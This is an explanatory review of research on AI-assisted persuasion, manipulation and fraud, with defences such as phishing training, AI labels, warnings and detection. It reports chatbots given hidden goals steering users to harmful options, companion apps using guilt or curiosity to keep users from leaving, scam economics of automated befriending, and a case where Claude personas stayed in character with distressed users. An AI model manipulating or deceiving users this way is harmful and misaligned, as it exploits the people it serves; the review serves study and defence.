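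Tailoring an argument to a reader's personal data doesn't guarantee that it will persuade them. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts about ten divisive issues in US politics. GPT-4 tailored its texts to each reader's profile, but they changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Training a much smaller model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Because every AI text was personalised, the study can't show how much the profiles contributed.

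A chatbot's memory of past conversations could be more useful than any of these profiles, because it may contain worries and plans that people have already discussed with it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier sessions, another's received a summary of a long questionnaire about them, and a third group's had only the current conversation.

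People's views of the chatbot changed over the five days, including how competent they thought it was and how close they felt to it. Most of this change came from repeated use and also happened without personalisation. The groups did differ in how receptive they were to advice and in what they disclosed about themselves. However, the study examined advice on subjects people had agreed to discuss, not attempts to persuade them. The chatbot's memory also covered less than two hours of conversation, while a commercial chatbot may have months of it.

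## Scams and manipulation over a whole conversation

A phishing email has one chance to work. If the recipient ignores it, the attacker usually doesn't find out why. In a conversation, every reply gives the attacker information about the person to use in the next message. The attacker can also build trust before asking for anything.

Romance-baiting scams do both. A scammer starts an online friendship or romance, then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them forced to do so by traffickers. Workers first message many strangers and ask those who answer about their job, family, daily schedule and investing experience. The team uses the answers to decide whom to drop, and workers spend weeks or months befriending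 the rest. A senior scammer takes over when it is time to ask for money. Victims can often withdraw small "profits" at first. The AI trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game learned a similar strategy, repaying generously at first and then keeping everything.

### What the first replies are worth

Scammers ask questions first because befriending every stranger can lose money. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 strangers would each eventually pay $5,000, and befriending one person takes $60 of labour. Befriending all 1,000 would cost $60,000 and bring in $50,000, a loss of $10,000.

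Now suppose the scammer first has a short chat with each stranger, at a cost of $1 per chat, and continues only with those who respond warmly. If 60% of the people who would pay respond warmly, compared with 10% of the others, the scammer continues with 6 people who would pay and 99 who would not. The total cost is $7,300 and the income is $30,000, for a profit of $22,700.

The short chat raises the share of payers among the people being befriended from 1% to 5.7%, without any profile collected in advance. It also records how each person behaved in nearly the same situation. Someone who answers a stranger's questions today will probably answer more tomorrow, and this kind of record worked best in the research on digital twins.

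### A week with an AI friend

In the Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues examined most closely, 87% of the staff worked on finding and befriending victims, almost entirely by text. To test whether an AI could do the befriending, the researchers had 22 people, mostly from a university community, chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day with each partner and believed both were human. One partner was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation, and the other was a university staff member with six hours of training. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship to friendship.

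The agent summarised each day's chat and used the summaries on later days, so it could return to things the person had mentioned. It also imitated human texting by delaying its replies and making small typing errors, and it sometimes restarted the conversation after a long silence.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) complied with the AI's request, and four (18%) complied with the human partner's. Participants also reported more trust in the AI than in the human partners on the study's combined scale (p = 0.007).

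The difference in installations is less certain than it looks from the percentages. With so few people, it would be significant on an exact test for paired results only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app.

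The human partners were also not real scammers, and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and described it as a good listener who took an interest in everything. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore have come more from attention than from skill. But an AI can give that attention to everyone, while a worker handling dozens of chats at once can't.

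Some participants suspected the AI partner at times, but nearly all accepted its explanations. For example, when it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Another possibility is that people could tell the two apart fairly easily but had no reason to try.

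Installing an app is a much smaller step than sending money, and a real scam can last for months. The researchers also told participants to keep talking, while many real targets stop replying in the first few days.

### Advice with a hidden aim

People already ask chatbots what to buy and how to handle their problems, so a chatbot with a hidden aim could take advantage of that without posing as a friend.

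In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people and assistants built on GPT-4o. Each person considered three made-up situations, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might be a likely scam or have a low price that hid a costly subscription. People rated the options, discussed them with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

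One assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

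The paper's abstract gives different figures for two of the financial groups, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal. In both sets of figures, the hidden goal raised harmful switches by more than 25 percentage points, and adding the list of techniques did not raise them further.

Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial situations, 13% of people whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the techniques. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% of either group did. The techniques may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

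These effects are large, but the situations made people easy to sway. The products had no brand names, the needs belonged to an imaginary customer, and nobody spent any money. All three assistants received the participant's scores on a short personality test, so the experiment can't show whether that information helped.

### When more manipulation adds little

Participants in the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues believed that real money was at stake. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a public policy, said how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred.

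About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the model for at least five turns. In one version, the model had a hidden goal of winning people over to one side, but was instructed not to deceive them or make things up. In the other, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Afterwards, participants could use some of their bonus pay to act on their final view by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen strategy or paying for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix. The percentages for changing sides cover only people who started on the opposite side.

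| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on the funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on the supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to the campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did. On health, only the version with manipulative instructions did. The effect on spending was much smaller and statistically significant only for investments, so changing what someone says they prefer evidently doesn't guarantee that they will spend money on it.

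Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The cards explain part of this difference. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the AI's way, the version told to manipulate considerably strengthened the views of 49% in finance and 59% in health. The cards did the same for 17% in finance and 58% in health. The odds of this strengthening were therefore 4.8 times as high with the AI as with the cards in finance, and about the same in health.

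Telling the model to manipulate changed its behaviour more than its results. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it had these instructions, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The share of people who changed sides was 49% with the instructions and 46% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions did improve the model's results on some other measures, including how many people changed sides on the supplements.

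People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. The tactics are also hard to count. The language model that identified them agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. Still, the number of manipulative tactics in a transcript seems to be a poor guide to how much the conversation changed someone's mind, which fits Sabour and colleagues' result.

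Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, for instance, they were more willing to commit money even though the conversations and cards strengthened fewer of their views. But these comparisons include the people who only read cards, so they show that responses in general vary between countries, not that the AI is better at manipulating people in one country than in another.

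### The moment of saying goodbye

A chatbot may not need to learn anything about a particular user if it can predict what any user will do at a given moment. On companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, a user who says goodbye is about to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three collections of chats with bots. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. The researchers then had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, where it exchanged four messages with each companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app.

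In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as guilt or a hint of something interesting to come. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this. The audit can't show whether the companies intended this behaviour. Some of it might come from characters written to be dramatic, or from training that rewards long conversations.

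To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
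| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Says that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

When the companion hinted that it had something more to say, people sent nearly 16 times as many messages as they did after an ordinary goodbye. The ratio is high because most people who got an ordinary goodbye left at once. The hint kept people in the conversation 82 seconds longer. It was the only tactic that worked mainly through curiosity, and people had to reply at least once to find out what the companion wanted to say.

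Many people stayed in the conversation without wanting to. In a sample of those who sent another message after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40% wrote something polite. Some were careful not to hurt the chatbot's feelings, even after it had described grabbing their arm.

Everyone in a group received the same sentence, so the effect required no profile of the individual user. It was enough to know that people feel obliged to answer when someone objects to their leaving. Another experiment found that the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. That hurts a company that depends on subscribers, but it would matter less to a scammer who needs the victim for only a few weeks.

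### Heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* tested whether a chatbot could use bodily signals, which people can't control as easily as their words, to help it persuade them. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size with each reply, along with instructions to infer how they felt and adapt its tone.

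Participants had their first two conversations, one with the signals and one without, before they knew about the sensing. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17).

Over all four conversations, people's opinions also shifted towards the chatbot's position by at least one point on a seven-point scale in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). The average shift was 0.57 points larger with the signals.

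These effects are large for such a small study, and they may not depend on the chatbot reading bodily signals accurately. When the researchers withheld the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's feelings and choose a tone. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had both the signals and the instructions, and a more assertive style may have been more persuasive whatever the signals showed. In a preliminary test, judges rarely saw the model adapt to emotion when it had only the instructions, so the signals did change what it wrote. Researchers could test whether the content of the signals mattered by giving the chatbot another person's heart rate and seeing whether it persuaded just as well.

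Halfway through the session, the researchers told participants about the sensing. In the next two conversations, the signals raised perceived persuasiveness by only 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. The disclosure may have caused the drop, but so could tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot, because the disclosure always came at the same point. The study found no evidence that the signals had less effect on people's opinions after the disclosure.

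### Documented cases from 2026

Researchers can't defraud their participants, so evidence about real fraud comes from courts, journalists and AI companies.

*Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (Money Talks News, 2026) reports that twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman admitted to a dating-app fraud that took $9 million from victims in 25 US states, Germany and Austria. They used AI-driven video. In another US case, prosecutors allege that a man posing as an American football star took $1.3 million. *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI* (Prada, 2026) describes the claim that the scammer filled the web with false information, which Google's AI then repeated as fact. If that is true, a victim who checked his story would have found support for it.

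In both cases, AI made a false identity more believable. The best evidence that scammers use AI in the conversations themselves comes from inside scam centres. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, using software built on American companies' AI models. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so most can only have received a few messages. The centre was probably sorting people by their first replies.

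Gressel and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews. All 34 insiders they asked about AI from mid-2024 onward reported using ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish messages or draft replies from the chat history. None described an AI that ran the whole friendship. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reported that the criminals OpenAI had banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working.

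OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia and aimed at young men in Indonesia, that used both an automated chatbot and people working with ChatGPT. *Fauxmantic Overtures* (le Roux, 2026), a report from the research company Graphika, describes social media accounts that used AI-made or AI-enhanced pictures and videos of supposed dating candidates to draw people into a scam run by Chinese operators.

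Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest case with published figures. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps for US users, advertised as fully human, in which three in four profiles were AI personas. According to *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, over 4,700 personas run by Anthropic's model Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026, or roughly 94 messages per recipient. Users had to buy credits to keep chatting.

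The apps moved each relationship through preset stages and flagged users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. When someone asked for a video call, a paid human took over. Some users told the personas about a serious illness or severe distress. In conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the possible harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these findings, and the company did not publish how much money the users lost. It says the cases in its report are not typical misuse.

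Criminals also go back to people who have already lost money. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that posed as law firms and US law enforcement to approach victims of fraud. These scammers know who has already paid, so they don't need to infer who is vulnerable from people's posts or personalities.

### What the estimates say

Estimates of the scale and cost of AI-assisted fraud are much less certain than the cases. Reuters reports that OpenAI thinks the fake agency in Cambodia probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* says US losses to romance scams rose 38% in a year. That figure covers all romance scams, and nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

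Costs may be changing quickly. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that price was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than a commercial model. By contrast, *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), which ran romance scams in a simulated online environment, estimates that AI agents built on medium-sized open models would cut the cost by more than 90%. Very small models were not capable enough, and the safety features of the leading models were effective. The dating apps show that safety features can fail in practice, although the Claude models involved were not from Anthropic's most capable classes.

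A fall in costs of that size would change which people are profitable to target. In the invented example from the start of this section, suppose that befriending someone costs $6 instead of $60 and the first short chat costs 10 cents. Screening the 1,000 strangers would then earn about $29,300, while befriending all of them would earn $44,000, because screening loses four of the ten people who would have paid. The scammer would earn more without trying to predict who will pay, and it would become worth pursuing people who respond coolly at first, whom a scam centre would drop today.

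## Training, warnings and automatic detection

Staff who click on an employer's fake phishing email usually see a short lesson straight away, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake.

The largest trials of phishing training have found little benefit or none. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who received the training failed later phishing tests more often than a control group.

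### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial with 19,789 employees of a large American medical centre. Each employee got one fake phishing email a month and stayed in one of five groups. In the control group, people who clicked on the email saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they got a lesson, either general or about that email, in the form of a page of advice or an interactive exercise.

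Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, 13.8% of the control group clicked, 1.7 percentage points more than in the trained groups. The average click rates for the four kinds of lesson were all between 11.9% and 12.2%, so explaining the actual email did no better than general advice.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker could cancel out the benefit of the training by writing a slightly more convincing email.

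One reason for the small effect is that only people who clicked got a lesson, and few did in any given month. Yet 56% of employees clicked at least once during the trial, so people who avoided one email could still click on a later one. More than half of the lessons also ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Fatigue doesn't seem to have been the cause, since people completed their first lesson about as often as later ones.

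Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

### Would better training work?

In the same trial, people who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who had been offered one but not completed it. The lessons may work when people finish them, or more careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that the second explanation accounts for the whole difference, because people who finished a page of static advice had no such advantage. But anyone could finish the static page by pressing a button at the bottom, whereas the interactive lesson required an answer to every question, so finishing it may have depended more on how careful people already were.

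In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) argue for repeated, mandatory training. They sent more than 13,000 test emails over a year to about 1,300 employees of 20 companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

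This study had no untrained group, and its emails varied too much for a simple comparison over time to be reliable. Some fooled nobody, and one fooled 36% of recipients. Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, but chance could produce this pattern without any learning. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails, the study's average, and nobody learned anything, about 78% of those who fell for one email would not fall for a second.

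The design of the lesson may matter too. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 test campaigns covering 19,341 employees at a large university. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. They estimate that the click and the lesson that followed it caused between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of this gap, and that lasting differences between people explain most of the rest. So the experience seems to have made people slightly more likely to click again, perhaps because nothing bad had happened to them.

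This effect largely disappeared when the lesson explained how phishing plays on emotions and mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious emails. However, each lesson accompanied only one of the 17 emails, so the lesson's effect is hard to separate from the email's.

Reminding people may work as well as training them. In a later study by Lain and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), people who got lessons did no better than people who only got an email warning them of the consequences of failing again, according to Ho and colleagues. The study also found that training people at a quieter time worked as well as training them immediately, and that rewards did not help.

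Some early evidence supports tailoring lessons to the individual. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes an academic pilot in which people who used a customised program scored 93 on average, compared with 85 for a commercial course and 82 for no training. But the pilot was small, and good scores soon after a lesson are weak evidence of how people will treat their email months later.

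Training people to report attacks looks more promising than training everyone to avoid them, because it needs only a few alert employees. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports exposed new campaigns quickly, and that people kept reporting over long periods. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported 5.6% of the test emails. If 50 people get the same email and each has a 5.6% chance of reporting it, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. Personalisation weakens this defence, because a filter can use a report of one message to find the others only if they share a sender, a link or some other feature it can recognise.

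### Telling people that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Experiments suggest that knowing this does little to protect people from persuasion.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a policy argument written by GPT-4o. Some readers saw it labeled as the work of an expert AI, others saw it labeled as the work of a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Their effect with the AI label differed from their effect with no label by 0.1 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), even though nearly everyone believed the label.

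Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live conversations between 1,500 UK adults and a chatbot built on GPT-5.6. The chatbot argued for a policy, using the most effective instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Participants saw no label, a prominent AI label, or the same label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

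| What participants saw | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label gave people almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. They did not know what the AI was trying to do, and seeing its instructions roughly halved its effect, though the study can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most.

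A fraudster would not provide this kind of disclosure, and honest senders who do may be judged more harshly for it. People who saw the instructions thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations lost trust by disclosing that they had used AI.

Labeling honest AI messages might make unlabeled scams more convincing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which warnings on some items made the items without warnings seem more credible. Similarly, if people come to expect labels on AI messages, they may be less suspicious of a scam that doesn't have one.

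### Warning people in advance

A general warning does not need the attacker's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had people read a short text before they talked with a chatbot about politics. The text explained that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may then present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

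The 48% is an average of percentage reductions across topics and kinds of argument. Orchinik and Rand also averaged the reductions in points and got 2.1. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter than a half, although the two averages may weight the experiments differently. Either way, the warning helped and required almost no resources.

Trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. But every chatbot in these experiments was used to persuade people. To find out whether a warning makes people more discerning or just harder to convince, researchers would also have to test it with a chatbot that gives balanced advice.

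Other warnings have changed what people think of a chatbot without clearly changing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it. The banner did not significantly reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything the study measured.

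The contrast between trust and influence may be weaker than the title implies. The banners that mentioned flattery lowered trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. The confidence intervals for the effect on belief extended to about 0.2, so a small benefit is possible. Still, the result resembles that of the study with bodily signals, where disclosure seemed to affect people's ratings of the chatbot more than its influence on them.

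A warning may have worked better against political arguments than against flattery because the two influence people differently. Someone who knows that an argument may be selective can discount its evidence. Flattery supports something the person already wants to believe, and the banners did not make people feel any less understood. Fraud may resemble either case, since a fake investment tip is an argument and a romance scam relies on a relationship.

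### Practising against manipulation

Another approach is to show people weakened examples of manipulation before they encounter real attempts. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to William McGuire's 1961 work and describes a field experiment in which researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos of manipulation techniques.

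*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. In five other studies with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but they became better at telling true from false only if they also got a reminder to think about accuracy.

Most of this research used posts, headlines and videos, but a manipulative chatbot may give ten useful answers for each misleading one. The user also has to decide what to do during the conversation. Talking to a helpful AI may not build the necessary skills either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations corrected false beliefs but did not make people better at spotting falsehoods on their own.

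### Detection by language models

A program can check every message without getting tired or distracted. Older spam filters often look for text or links that people have already reported, which works poorly when an AI writes a new message for each target. A language model can instead infer the sender's goal from the message.

Heiding and colleagues tested automatic detection as well as the attack. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of their study, describes how they showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender's address, subject and text of 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. They asked it how likely each email was to be suspicious. With a cut-off of 50%, Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms.

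The 97.25% means Claude missed ten emails. All ten must have been among the 53 ordinary phishing emails taken from online databases, because Claude caught only 81% of those. It caught every personalised email, including nine written by human experts. This is encouraging, but the 301 AI-written emails all came from the researchers' own tool. Claude also often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so it might do worse on a message from a colleague's hijacked account.

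The absence of false alarms is much weaker evidence because there were only 18 legitimate emails. Even if Claude wrongly flagged 15% of all legitimate emails, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 18.

False alarms matter so much because most emails are legitimate. Similarly, matches between accounts become unreliable when most of the targets are not in the database. Suppose an office gets 100,000 emails and one in 1,000 is phishing. A detector with a hit rate of 97% catches 97 of the 100 attacks. The table shows how many legitimate emails it also flags.

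| False alarm rate | Legitimate emails flagged | Share of flagged emails that are phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,985 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, staff would see ten false alarms for every real attack and would probably start to ignore the warnings. If the detector blocked flagged emails instead, the office would lose 999 legitimate messages. Carefully targeted attacks are rarer still. If they make up one email in 100,000, even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 1% of the flagged emails would be real attacks.

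Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Results also depend on the question the model is asked. In a smaller test with 20 emails, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* compared asking models about an email's purpose with asking how suspicious it was. When asked about suspicion, Claude classified all 20 correctly, while Mistral's model flagged many of the legitimate ones.

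These models date from 2024, and current ones are probably better detectors. But attackers can use better models too, and they can test a message on a detector before sending it, much as Dezfouli and colleagues first trained their adversary on simulated people.

Scams in phone calls or long chats are harder to detect, and there is less evidence about detecting them. A romance scam may consist only of friendly conversation for the first few weeks. A detector that waits for clear signs of fraud may therefore warn the victim too late, while one that reacts earlier will flag many real friendships.

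Researchers have begun to build tools to detect manipulation by chatbots. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, and *AI Watchdog* uses AI agents to detect them during a conversation. But in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues and by Sabour and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden aim was often about as persuasive without special instructions to manipulate as with them. An attacker could therefore drop the tactics that are easiest to detect and lose little persuasiveness.

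### A password meter that knows your old passwords

Defenders can also use the same kind of model as attackers. Ordinary password meters estimate how hard a password is to guess for someone who knows nothing about the user. In *Beyond Credential Stuffing* (2019), Pal, Daniel and colleagues built a meter that also considers the user's old passwords.

The password meter uses a model trained on a collection of leaks with 1.4 billion pairs of email addresses and passwords. The model turns each password into a list of 100 numbers, based on fragments of one to four characters, so that passwords the same person tends to choose get similar lists. If a new password is too similar to an old one, the meter rates it as unsafe.

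The table shows how often each meter gave new passwords its lowest rating. The first two columns cover passwords that the researchers' own attack could guess from one old password, and the last covers those that none of the targeted attacks they tested could guess within 1,000 tries.

| Meter | Guessed within 10 tries | Guessed within 1,000 tries | Not guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meter | 12% | 9% | 8% |
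| The same meter, given the old password | 40% | 29% | 8% |
| Personal meter | 100% | 96% | 20% |
| Personal meter, compressed to 3 MB | 99% | 96% | 31% |

The personal meter raises many false alarms, but these do little harm because the user only has to think of another password. Vulnerable passwords are also common. The researchers' attack could guess about 16% of new passwords within 1,000 tries, even when the user had not reused the old one exactly. Conditions are much less favourable for email, because attacks are rare and a false alarm may hide an important message.

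The simplest time to use the meter is when someone changes a password, because they type the old one anyway. The compressed version can run on the user's computer, so it doesn't need to send rejected passwords to the site. Pal and colleagues left open how to explain the warning to users, who may not understand why a long new password was rejected.

### An equivalent for messages

The closest equivalent for messages is a warning that appears when an advert seems to match the reader's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested one with real political adverts from Facebook. A language model estimated how much each advert would appeal to people who were open to new experiences, and the researchers compared this with participants' scores on a personality test. For half of the matching adverts,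 a pop-up said that the style seemed tailored to the reader, probably because of targeting.

In three studies with 1,767 participants in total, people again rated matching adverts as more persuasive than others, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. Each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the ratings, but none measured changes in opinion. According to Carrella and colleagues, the earlier study *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* found that learning about their own personality helped people spot targeted adverts, but it did not test whether this made the adverts less persuasive.

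The password meter lets people remove a weakness before any attack begins, by picking a different password. A message warning can't do this, because someone who learns that an advert matches their personality still has the same personality. They may also reasonably conclude that they just like the advert.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* proposes giving each user a profile of their own vulnerabilities. A spam filter could use it to adapt to the user's biases, and a training program could use it to choose examples. The profiling tool could also identify public information that helps attackers but is of little use to the user, who could then delete it. The proposal is untested. A filter would have to store a profile that would be valuable to attackers if stolen, and it would need to predict what fools a particular person, which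 models based on general profiles do poorly.

An employer that runs phishing tests has a record of how each person responded to similar messages. This record has some predictive value. At the university in Hydari and colleagues' study, people who clicked on one email were about twice as likely as others to click on the next. The employer could give these people extra protection, but only about one person in eight clicked on a typical email. On these figures, people who clicked on one email would account for only about a quarter of the clicks on the next, and the rest would come from people who had not clicked on the first.

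## Protections that do not depend on the target's judgement

However good the training or the filter, some people will still be fooled, and an employer can't tell in advance who most of them will be. Another kind of defence limits what the attacker gains from fooling them, which makes predicting people less useful even though they are as predictable as before. This works best for logins, where a computer can check what a person would otherwise have to judge.

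### Random passwords and limits on guessing

A password manager generates passwords at random and stores them, so users don't have to invent or remember them. If each of 15 characters is equally likely to be any of 94 letters, digits and symbols, there are 94¹⁵ possible passwords. That is about 98 bits of entropy, and the min-entropy is the same because all the passwords are equally likely. An attacker with k guesses succeeds with probability k/94¹⁵, however good their model, because there is no pattern to learn.

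An old password doesn't help either. For two random passwords, P(B | A) is simply P(B). Given one old password and 100 guesses, Li and Wang's model opened 47% of common users' accounts. If those users had let a manager choose a new random password for each site, it would have opened practically none. (A chatbot is no substitute for a manager, as the model that gave the same password 18 times out of 50 shows.)

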